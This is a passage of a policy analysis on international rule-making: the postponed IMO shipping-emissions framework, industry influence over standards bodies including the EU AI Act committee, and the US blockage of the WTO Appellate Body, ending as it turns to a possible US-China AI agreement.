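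| Fuel | Price per gigajoule |
|---|---|
| Conventional fuel oil | $22.78 |
| Conventional fuel oil with the 2028 charge | $25.41 |
| Blend with 24% biofuel | $27.00 |
| Liquefied natural gas | $28.48 |
| Sustainable methanol | $48.47 |

At these prices, the charge would not have made any of the alternatives cheaper than oil in its first year. The framework relied on rewards for clean fuels and on targets that tightened every year.

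### The vote that postponed it

Members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. The United States had left the talks and did not vote. Formal adoption, planned for October, required a two-thirds majority of the MARPOL parties voting, but postponing it required only a simple majority. Saudi Arabia proposed a year's delay.

| | With the framework | Against it | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
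| Approval, April 2025 | 63 | 16 | 24 |
| Motion to postpone, October 2025 | 49 (against delay) | 57 (for delay) | 21 |
| Positions in debate, spring 2026 | 59 | 51 (for reopening it) | |

The spring 2026 figures show a majority for the framework, but one far short of two-thirds, according to University College London researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*.

Before the October vote, the United States campaigned for months to defeat the framework and threatened its supporters with tariffs, levies and visa restrictions (Bloomberg's *Trump Is Strong-Arming the World to Keep It Using Fossil Fuels* (2025)). Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters also opposed it. Nobody knows how many governments gave in to the threats. Some developing countries feared higher food prices, as Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* reports, and some governments may have favoured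 the framework but wanted more time. But the United States became the leading opponent between April and October, which is the most obvious reason for such a large swing.

Negotiators met repeatedly in 2026 without resolving their differences. At the committee's session from 30 November to 4 December, they did not reconvene the meeting that could have adopted the framework. The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision could complicate implementation (Gao 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Members instead approved an outline for a new text, to be negotiated in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

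The outline is weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline starts with one set of targets instead of two and leaves their level open. The outline would also let companies that miss a target invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns, an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. A shipowner could profit from missing the target. Owners may therefore gain from the delay, but that does not mean they caused it.

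### Where the shipowners stood

The International Chamber of Shipping had changed its position by then. It proposed its own global levy in 2021, and in early 2025 it joined dozens of governments in proposing a charge on ships' emissions. It has commercial reasons to prefer a global rule. If every ship pays, no owner loses business to a competitor that doesn't, and owners can pass on much of the cost through freight rates. Regional charges are another reason. The EU has charged ships for emissions since 2024, and in a joint statement in April 2026 the main owners' bodies warned against "overlapping regional and national decarbonisation schemes" (BIMCO).

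This support had limits. In May 2026 the Chamber said many governments could not adopt a global framework "unless further adjustments are made" (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*). Some owners openly opposed the plan. Shortly before the October vote, a group of large shipping companies, including several Greek ones and Saudi Arabia's Bahri, announced "grave concerns" about it. Greece, whose companies own more shipping than those of any other country, then abstained, although the EU supported the framework. The owners may have changed Greece's vote, but Greece also faced the American threats.

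In April 2025 the tanker owners' association, Intertanko, complained that negotiators had shut it out of much of the closed-door bargaining over targets, according to Riviera Maritime Media's *MEPC 83 outcomes on greenhouse gas, plastic and URN*. An industry that controlled the agency would be unlikely to have been excluded in this way.

The open registries did not act as a bloc either. The US State Department named Liberia and Panama among the countries that backed its efforts to have other proposals considered, while the Marshall Islands had campaigned for a levy for years. All three depend on foreign shipowners, so competition for ships cannot by itself explain their positions. Liberia and Panama may have listened to shipowners, but both also have close ties to Washington and good reason to avoid a quarrel.

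### When tanker owners lost

The IMO has imposed expensive rules on owners before, including the tanker rules that figure in the dispute between Downs and colleagues and the managerial school. After delivering their oil, tankers used to fill some of their cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and rinse out others. They then pumped the dirty water into the sea, with about 400 tonnes of oil on an average voyage. MARPOL limited how much oil a ship could discharge and required tankers to install equipment that made most of the discharges unnecessary. Depending on its age, a tanker needed separate ballast tanks, a system for washing its cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water, or both. Mitchell's *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995) compares the discharge limits with the equipment requirements.

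| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | On the high seas, at most 60 litres of oil per mile, and 1/15,000 of cargo capacity per voyage | Separate ballast tanks, crude oil washing, or both |
| Industry's view | Preferred them as cheaper | Opposed them |
| Who could detect a breach | Aircraft and naval patrols, or inspectors where the ship next loaded oil | Inspectors in any port |
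| Who could punish it | For breaches of the 60-litre limit, only the flag state | Any port state, which could also detain the ship |

*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994) found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the rules requiring separate ballast tanks on tankers than with the limits on discharging oil, even though owners had more financial reason to follow the discharge limits. Separate tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage. Careful handling of the waste could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage.

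One reason is that any oil saved belonged to the cargo's owner, so an independent tanker company gained less by saving it. The main reason is that a captain could discharge oil at night, far from any patrol, and the case might go to a flag state that wanted to keep the owner's business. The equipment rules largely removed the choice to discharge. An owner who wanted a tanker without the equipment needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it, and the ship would still risk detention in every port. Mitchell concludes that the equipment rules worked because they prevented violations instead of just deterring them. The comparison is unusually good evidence that design matters, because both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same years.

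Inspectors would find it harder to check compliance with the Net-Zero Framework than to check a ballast tank. Methanol made with renewable power is chemically the same as methanol made from natural gas, so they would have to rely on documents tracing the fuel to its source.

Like the shipowners, most shipping states objected to the equipment rules, but they agreed to them largely to avert an American proposal to require double hulls, which would have cost more. The owners lost because a powerful member wanted strict rules and could propose more expensive ones.

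### Owners, flags and Washington

Shipowners have more access to the IMO than most industries have to a UN agency, and they probably helped to delay climate rules before 2018. It remains unproven that this amounted to capture, since developing countries had their own reasons to oppose a charge and the agency's secrecy hides the best evidence. Competition among flag states is a separate problem that mainly affects enforcement. It did much to undermine the discharge limits, but it matters less when any port can inspect and detain a ship.

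Neither explains the postponement of October 2025 well. Coercion by the United States and opposition from oil exporters probably decided that vote. The voting rules helped, since postponement needed only a simple majority while adoption needed two-thirds. American pressure, which had once pushed the IMO into rules that shipowners opposed, this time blocked a charge that their main association had been willing to accept.

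## Do companies control the bodies that write technical standards?

Shipping companies place staff on some national delegations at the IMO. Company staff also do much of the drafting in the bodies that write technical standards. A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the size of a shipping container or the way a laboratory measures tar in cigarette smoke. Standards are voluntary, but governments often write them into law, and a text that companies helped to draft then works much like regulation.

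### From a working group to the law

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most products, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical ones. Each has one member per country, usually a national standards body such as Germany's DIN. Experts draft a standard in a working group, national delegations revise it in a committee, and the members vote. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts, and their members must adopt every European standard and withdraw conflicting national ones. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency.

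| | Who votes | How companies take part | What a standard needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies | As experts and delegates | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies | As experts and delegates | A majority weighted by country size |
| ITU | Governments | As fee-paying members with their own proposals | Usually consensus; routine standards can pass without a vote |

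A national standards body decides its position in a "mirror committee", which companies can join for a fee. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. Employers normally pay for their experts' time and travel. In Europe, four groups representing small firms, consumers, workers and the environment receive EU money to take part, but they cannot vote. The trade unions' grant averages €366,000 a year to cover standards on every subject, according to the European Commission.

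One of the two main ways standards gain legal force is through a 1995 World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement. It requires governments that regulate a product to base their rules on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. A government that follows the standard is fairly safe from a trade complaint, but one that sets stricter rules may have to justify them.

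The EU's route is more direct. The Commission asks for a standard to support a law, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that companies following the standard comply with the law, which is known as a "presumption of conformity". A company may comply in another way, but then has to prove that it does.

### Why early information matters

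In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a study of ISO and the IEC, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli reject the idea that experts simply find the best technical answer. Several solutions usually work, and choosing one creates winners and losers because a company whose solution is rejected may have to redesign its products.

A company needs money and expertise to get its way on an international standard, but they are not enough. It also has to hear about a proposal early, because changing a draft becomes much harder once other countries have settled their positions. It then needs a national body that can present one clear position abroad. Most European countries have a single national body that passes information down to companies and their views back up. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, loosely coordinated by a national institute. Büthe and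 Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and several European countries, and found that American firms tended to learn of new work later than European firms and had less influence, despite their wealth.

Their evidence relies on companies' own reports of their influence. It concerns contests between companies, so it is weaker evidence about contests between companies and the public. But consumer groups and unions have less money than any large company and often hear about proposals later, so the same reasoning suggests they would usually lose.

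### Microsoft's document format

In December 2006 an industry association adopted Microsoft's format for office documents, Office Open XML, and sent it to ISO and the IEC through a fast-track process that skips most of the committee stage. The text was more than 6,000 pages long. ISO already had a standard for the same purpose, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Some governments had begun to insist on standard formats, so Microsoft risked losing sales.

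| | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least 66.7% | 17 of 32 (53%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| All votes against | At most 25% | 18 of 69 (26%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined Sweden's mirror committee shortly before it voted in August 2007. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in return for joining, and Microsoft called the offer a mistake. The Swedish standards body annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

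After the first ballot failed, the format's sponsors proposed changes in response to about a thousand comments. Delegates had five days in Geneva to consider the changes, and they settled most of them in a single vote without discussing each one. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the final approval and lost.

The Swedish episode is direct evidence that Microsoft tried to pack a committee. But IBM lobbied hard on the other side, and Microsoft had to accept many corrections after its first defeat. The process produced two standards for the same job, which is awkward for an organisation meant to promote common standards. However, it also gave other software makers a public description of the format most offices were already using.

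### The smoking machine and the pig drug

ISO's cigarette test did more harm. A machine takes a 35-millilitre puff once a minute, and the tiny holes that manufacturers put in filters are left open. These holes let in air, which dilutes the smoke. Smokers often cover them with their fingers or lips and take larger puffs. From 2004, EU law limited cigarettes to 10 milligrams of tar, measured by ISO's method. When the Dutch public health institute RIVM tested 100 kinds of cigarette in 2018 with larger puffs and blocked holes, it measured between two and 26 times as much tar as ISO's method did.

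*Whose standard is it, anyway?*, a 2001 article by Stella Bialous and Derek Yach, uses internal industry documents to show how tobacco companies shaped ISO's method for testing cigarettes by machine. The companies did most of the technical work through their own research association, which passed its methods to ISO's tobacco committee, and their employees filled many of the national delegations. Company scientists had long known that smokers inhaled more than the machine recorded. No machine can copy every smoker, and the method is partly based on a 1967 American government test designed to compare brands. But filter holes distort even that comparison, because they make some brands look much milder in the test than they are in use. In 2018 ISO published a more intense smoking method and kept the old one.

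Companies also take part in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards for two UN agencies, but only governments vote. *Cracking the Codex*, a 1993 study by British campaigners, found that about a quarter of the participants in its meetings came from industry and about 1% from public-interest groups. In 2012 members voted 69 to 67 to permit small residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner. The United States, where farmers used the drug and its manufacturer was based, supported the decision, while the EU and China, which had banned the drug, opposed it.

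Codex's scientific advisers had judged the residues safe, while the EU's food safety agency objected that the only human study involved six men. The vote divided governments that disagreed about the science and had different farming interests. The manufacturer benefited from the result, but American farmers and trade officials wanted it too, so the vote does not show that the company controlled Codex. The EU and China kept their bans.

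### When rivals check each other

Companies dominated the committees in both the document and tobacco cases, so membership alone cannot explain why the tobacco standard turned out so much worse. A better explanation is that the document companies wanted different things. In a dispute over compatibility, every company benefits from a common standard but prefers its own version, and rivals have a reason to expose each other's errors. Customers also notice if two products don't work together.

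A safety standard usually costs all producers money and protects people who don't sit on the committee that writes it. If a weak test helps every tobacco company, none of them has a reason to object, and smokers can't tell that the number on the packet is wrong. Some companies profit from strict safety rules, such as laboratories that sell testing or manufacturers whose products already pass. The number of committee members who work for companies therefore matters less than whether any of those companies would gain from a stricter rule.

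### Who writes the AI Act's standards

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate, well documented and under human oversight. It leaves the details to harmonised standards being written by JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. Some of the standards concern discrimination and other fundamental rights, which EU product standards had not covered before.

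The committee does not publish its membership, but *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used LinkedIn and other public pages to identify 143 people who appeared to belong to it. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Academics and think tanks accounted for 16% and civil society for 9%. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made much the same point and then turned out to have the same line manager.

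The European Commission told the group in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the business share could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 missing people work for. Consultants may also be more likely than officials to advertise their membership, since it helps them find clients. The Commission conceded at the time that industry was in the majority and said this was natural for technical work. In February 2026, however, it cited an internal survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The results are on a platform closed to the public, and "independents" could include consultants.

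Neither count measures companies' influence over the votes, which national bodies cast. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although they had to present the position their national committee had agreed. The companies also have different interests. One of them, DEKRA, sells testing and certification and could profit from strict requirements.

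The best test of capture so far is a dispute over quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products in line with the law. Large American technology companies wanted to reuse an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. That standard mainly addresses risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights. One committee member said the international definition would have allowed companies to weigh human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote a separate one, EN 18286.

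So the companies lost an important dispute, though the same Microsoft employee also edited the European standard. The consumer body ANEC, which took part from the beginning, has welcomed the result, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But EN 18286 mostly prescribes procedures, and a company can follow them well and still sell a discriminatory system. Standards for measuring bias or accuracy will be a harder test of whether companies control these bodies.

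### One standard finished, the rest late

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, and JTC 21 missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone had delayed work on quality management by more than a year. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts and aimed to have the main standards available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Several committee members warned that the change could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

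EN 18286 came out in July 2026, and the Commission published its reference in October, which gave it legal effect (Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). As of December 2026, it appears to be the only AI Act standard with that status. In late October, the Parliament's timeline listed the others as in development, and the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots.

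Partly because the standards were late, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of stalling on purpose. Companies did gain time, but there is also an innocent explanation for the delay. Nobody had written standards for fundamental rights before, and when the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed their requirements were. Companies also have less to gain from stalling now. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready (Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026)), so further delay to the standards would deprive companies of the easiest way to comply.

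Minutes and early working drafts could help settle the question, but outsiders cannot see them. The public can read and comment on a draft standard only once the committee has finished it and opened a public enquiry. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Commission replied that drafts are not yet law, and that applying its usual conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the companies whose expertise the committee needs. The second point is a fair objection to banning company experts, but a much weaker one to naming their employers. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

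Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw would go further and have the Commission lead the writing of politically contested rules as "common specifications" (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). That would put officials in charge, but companies also lobbied heavily over the AI Act. In October 2026, the Commission proposed to clarify when it can use such specifications and to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*).

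### Facial recognition at the ITU

The *Financial Times* reported in December 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, had made all the recent proposals for surveillance standards at the ITU, and that members had approved about half of them. Some drafts went beyond compatibility and described uses such as police checks on people in public places. One required systems to store details such as race and skin colour. Many developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own.

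Few rival companies took part, so they provided little check. American firms tend to do this kind of work at ISO, the IEC or industry consortia, so the Chinese share of ITU proposals overstates Chinese influence on standards generally. The report also did not establish that an approved standard led any country to buy or use surveillance equipment that it would otherwise have refused. Since the Chinese government encourages its companies to propose standards, their success may reflect the state's influence as much as their own.

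### Capture in one committee, delay in another

The cigarette test is the clearest case of capture. Internal documents show how the companies shaped the test method, and measurements show that the method defeated the purpose of a legal limit. Microsoft's campaign succeeded partly because the procedures were poorly designed. The Swedish committee admitted voters just before a ballot, and the fast track left little time to examine a huge text. At Codex, the trouble came mainly from disagreement between governments.

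The AI standards have so far failed by being late, mainly because the task is difficult and the law depended on standards nobody had yet written. Capture would be a more likely explanation if the remaining standards dropped measurable requirements after the companies objected, and the Commission accepted those standards anyway.

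## How did one member disable the WTO's appeals court?

A government that ignores an international standard when it regulates a product may face a complaint at the WTO. Trade lawyers often called the WTO's dispute system, created in 1995, the strongest enforcement in international law. But since December 2019, a government that loses a case has usually been able to block the ruling by appealing, because the United States has kept the appeals court empty.

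### From complaint to retaliation

Under GATT, the WTO's predecessor, a ruling took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Under the WTO's current treaty text, the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a ruling takes effect unless every member present agrees to reject it, and the winning government has no reason to agree.

A complaining government first asks the other side for talks. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, it can request a panel, usually of three trade experts, and the other side can block the request only once. Either government can appeal the panel's ruling on points of law to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Three of its members hear each appeal. A government that loses gets a "reasonable period" to comply, which as a guideline should not exceed 15 months. If it does not comply or agree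 on compensation, the winner can suspend some of its own trade commitments to the loser, usually by raising tariffs, up to the value of the harm.

| Decision | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|
| Create a panel, at the second request | Every member, including the complainant |
| Adopt a panel's ruling | Every member, including the winner, or an appeal |
| Adopt an appeal ruling | Every member, including the winner |
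| Authorise retaliation | Every member, including the winner |
| Appoint someone to the Appellate Body | Any one member |

The threat of retaliation could make even the largest economies comply with rulings. President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003. The EU had prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including oranges from Florida, a state Bush needed to win. He lifted the steel tariffs within a month.

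Governments used the system heavily. According to the WTO Chairs Programme (2024), members had brought 621 disputes by the end of 2023, and about 350 of these went to panels. The International Court of Justice, which can hear disputes on any subject, took on 178 cases between 1947 and mid-2020. The programme also reports a high rate of compliance with rulings, which WTO officials have often put at about 90%.

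Compliance could be slow, though, and the winner got nothing for harm suffered before the deadline. The United States lost a case over music copyright in 2000 and still has not changed its law. In February 2026 it submitted another status report on the case, and the EU replied that it would like to resolve the matter as soon as possible (EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026)). Retaliation also gives a small country little leverage. Antigua won a case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 an arbitrator capped its retaliation at $21 million a year, and in 2013 WTO members authorised it to retaliate, but the United States never complied.

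### How seven seats became none

Members of the Appellate Body serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. The Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean member in 2016 because it disagreed with his rulings. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, whoever the candidate was.

| Date | What happened | Members left |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | | 7 |
| June to December 2017 | Two terms end and one member resigns | 4 |
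| September 2018 | The United States refuses a second term for Shree Servansing of Mauritius | 3 |
| 10 December 2019 | Two more terms end | 1 |
| Late 2020 | The last term ends | 0 |

Servansing's departure left three members, the minimum needed to hear an appeal (Raja, 2018, *US blocks AB member Servansing's reappointment*). When two of them left in December 2019, the court could no longer hear new appeals. WITA's *The WTO Dispute Settlement System* (2019) counted 14 appeals pending that week, and the departing members finished only a few of them.

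Governments could still file appeals. Under the treaty, members cannot adopt a panel's ruling until any appeal is over, so a government that loses can block the ruling indefinitely by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. Lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". It works rather like the objections that let members of fisheries bodies opt out of catch limits, except that a government can wait until it has lost a case before using it.

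A WTO official counted 25 such appeals by September 2026, four of them in the previous year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* gives a higher count of 32 by April 2025, probably because it includes appeals left over from 2019. Indonesia used one to protect its nickel ore export ban after the EU won a case against it. After a panel ruled against some of its clean-energy tax credits, the United States itself appealed in February 2026. On the day it appealed, it also blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

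By 24 November 2026, members had proposed filling the seats 102 times. Colombia presented the latest proposal on behalf of 132 members, and only the United States opposed it (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

### The American complaints

The United States says the Appellate Body invented obligations that members never accepted, and in October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The treaty does say that rulings "cannot add to or diminish the rights and obligations" of members.

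The best-known example concerns dumping, which means exporting a product for less than its home price. Suppose a foreign company charges $100 at home and makes two sales in the United States, one at $90 and one at $110. On average, it has not dumped. But American officials used a method called zeroing, which counted the $110 sale as zero dumping rather than minus $10. That left $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, enough for a 5% duty. The Appellate Body ruled against zeroing in a series of cases. The United States replied that nothing in the anti-dumping agreement forbade it, and that the agreement requires panels to accept any permissible reading of an unclear clause.

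The second complaint, about precedent, grew partly out of the same dispute. In a case Mexico brought, a panel sided with the United States on zeroing despite earlier appeal rulings. In 2008 the Appellate Body reversed the panel and said panels should normally follow its interpretations. The United States objects to this in its *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (USTR, 2025), and says its concerns have "persisted across U.S. Administrations".

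The United States also complained that the Appellate Body missed its deadlines. The treaty allows at most 90 days for an appeal, and from about 2011 the Appellate Body often took longer without asking the governments involved. Finally, the United States objected that Appellate Body members whose terms had ended sometimes stayed on to finish their cases, under a rule that the Appellate Body had written for itself.

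Defenders of the Appellate Body answer that governments could not plan if the same words meant something different in every case. Negotiators had also left parts of the treaty vague because they disagreed, so somebody had to decide what those parts meant. Members can override an interpretation by a three-quarters vote, but they have never done so. The WTO Appellate Body's *Appellate Body 2013 Workload Paper* (2013) attributed the delays to bigger cases. Panel reports had more than doubled in length to an average of about 364 pages, and the Appellate Body's members had to read all of them.

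The United States has a reasonable case on zeroing and an undeniable one on the 90 days. The three-quarters vote was a poor safeguard because members almost never vote, so in practice nobody could correct the Appellate Body when it made a mistake. But the court also served American interests, since the United States has brought 124 complaints, more than any other member, and complainants usually win at least part of their case.

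### Lost legitimacy or a refusal to be bound?

If the court's conduct was the problem, a promise to correct it should have helped. In late 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision to restate the 90-day limit, declare that rulings do not create precedent, and stop the court's members from taking new cases in the last 60 days of their terms. The African countries suggested enlarging the court to nine members, with single seven-year terms so that nobody would need reappointment (DT Next's *African nations join majority in opposing US blockage at WTO*).

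The United States rejected Walker's text. It said the treaty already contained most of these rules, and that members first had to understand why the Appellate Body had felt free to ignore them. This is a fair objection to repeating the rules, but Washington did not propose stronger ones. The reform paper it circulated in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

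American conduct towards panels is more revealing, because the complaints were about the Appellate Body. In December 2022 panels ruled against the tariffs that Trump had put on steel and aluminium in 2018 in the name of national security. The Biden administration rejected the rulings and appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not hear the cases because the United States was still blocking appointments to it (Howse, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*). The administration held that no panel may review what a country considers necessary for its security. When the United States refused for the 90th time to let appointments go ahead, in September 2025, the second Trump administration said it would advance American interests while preserving American sovereignty (Kanth, 2025, *WTO*).

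Most other members have accepted the court's right to decide even after painful defeats, so it had not lost legitimacy in general. Some shared American worries about overreach, but they wanted to repair the court rather than close it. The American complaints probably began as real objections to particular rulings, which explains why an Obama official began the effort that disabled the court under Trump. But they do not explain why the United States has kept blocking the court despite every offer to address them. By now the better explanation is that the United States does not want to be bound by rulings on trade measures it considers important, especially measures aimed at China or justified by security.

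### The flaw in the rules

The founders removed the veto from every stage of a case but kept it for appointments, perhaps because nobody expected a member to refuse all candidates. Under the treaty, vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", which the majority reads as a duty. But the treaty has no fallback if members do not fill them, such as letting judges stay until successors are appointed or making panel rulings final when no court exists.

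Members may have been able to fill the Appellate Body's seats by vote, since the agreement that founded the WTO allows votes when consensus fails. Pan (2025), in *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*, looks for solutions of this kind in the law of international organisations. But the dispute rules specifically require consensus, so a vote would be open to legal challenge. Many governments also fear that outvoting the United States would drive it out of the WTO, or that others would later outvote them.

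A successful vote would have stopped Indonesia and other members from avoiding rulings against them, but it would not have made the United States obey the new judges. The bad rule therefore explains why one member's refusal disabled the court for everyone, but not why the United States refused.

### What still works

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and others set up a replacement among themselves, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses a clause of the treaty that lets two governments agree to binding arbitration. Participants promise to take appeals against each other to three arbitrators instead of to the disabled appeals court, which cannot hear them.

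Cambodia became the 62nd participant in the WTO appeal arbitration arrangement (MPIA) in September 2026, and the participants together account for over 60% of world trade (McLoone, 2026, *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*). The count of 62 is inflated because it includes both the EU and each of its 27 member countries. A ministerial statement that March listed 34 participants, counting the EU as one (Global Affairs Canada, 2026, *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA*). The list includes Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States, India, Indonesia or South Korea.

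The arrangement has decided two appeals. In 2022 arbitrators ruled mostly for the EU against Colombia's duties on frozen fries, and Colombia later reported that it had complied. In 2025 they ruled for the EU against Chinese court orders that kept patent owners from suing abroad. Both awards came within 90 days, so appeals need not be as slow as they became at the Appellate Body. The United States accuses the arrangement of repeating the Appellate Body's overreach, according to *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, a blog post of April 2026. India argues that an arrangement among only the willing members undermines decisions by consensus.

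Two appeals in six years are too few to judge the arrangement by, but it may matter more for the appeals it prevents. Outside the arrangement, Turkey and the EU agreed on one-off arbitration over medicines, one of the cases in Pahis (2024), *Appeals after the Appellate Body*. In other disputes, governments have given up their right to appeal, or have asked members to keep postponing a panel report while they negotiate, as China and Turkey are doing over Turkish measures on electric cars. Howse finds that panels still follow the Appellate Body's past rulings.

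In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes (EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). A losing government can still face retaliation. In December 2025, members authorised the EU to retaliate against the United States over duties on Spanish olives, in a case the United States had not appealed.

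Governments still bring disputes to the WTO, but less often than before its appeals court closed. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's head, calls it a myth that the system has stopped functioning, and the Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new disputes since the closure. That is about eight a year, compared with about 24 a year from 1995 to 2019. Some governments have probably stopped bringing cases that they expect to end in an appeal no one can hear.

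The system has also done little to restrain the American tariffs of 2025 and 2026, the largest challenge to its rules so far. In November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on extra American duties of 25% and 12.5%. The United States blocked that request but cannot block a second. If Brazil wins, though, the United States can appeal to the disabled court.

Most trade still follows WTO rules. Okonjo-Iweala estimated in 2025 that about 72% of world goods trade took place on the WTO's basic terms, down from about 80%. Under those terms, a country offers all members the same tariff. Companies and governments have their own reasons to keep trading, so this does not show that the court was unnecessary.

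### Yaoundé and after

In 2022 members promised to have a working dispute system again by 2024, but they missed the deadline. At their March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, they spent a day on WTO reform without a meaningful result, in Trade β Blog's judgment. They could not even agree to extend a 28-year-old ban on customs duties on downloads and streaming, so the ban lapsed on the last day of the conference.

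The WTO's General Council met in October and again decided nothing on reform (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Delegates have gone back to information sessions on disputes. On 27 October they discussed making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void by ending all appeals. Like any change to the dispute rules, this needs consensus. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, conclude that many of the proposals under discussion would weaken appellate review. Van den Bossche has an interest in the matter, since he sat on the Appellate Body until 2017 and his seat was one of the first left empty.

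### Diagnosis, and the finding on trade treaties

The appeals court stopped working mainly because a powerful member, the United States, refused to be bound by it, and a flaw in the court's design let that refusal disable it for every member. The court's loss of legitimacy played a smaller part. This diagnosis would look wrong if the United States accepted a court with firm deadlines whose rulings set no precedent, but it has not asked for one despite several chances.

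Hoffman and colleagues found that trade treaties work, and this case does not refute them, since their data come almost entirely from years when the court was open. The case also does not prove that enforcement was why the treaties worked. Under GATT, a losing government could block any ruling, yet the legal scholar Robert Hudec found in 1993 that governments with valid complaints had got full or partial satisfaction in almost nine cases out of ten. Trade has also continued since 2019, although the pandemic and the new tariffs make it hard to isolate the effect of losing the court.

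The case shows that a treaty's built-in enforcement can depend on its members' continued consent. The WTO's penalties were among the strongest in any treaty, and they worked on the United States in 2003, when it still accepted the court. But there was no penalty for refusing to appoint the court's judges.

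## Which of these failures would an AI agreement face?

A limit on advanced AI would most need to bind the United States and China. The United States' refusal to be bound closed the WTO's appeals court. The two countries have begun to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

### What exists in December 2026

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

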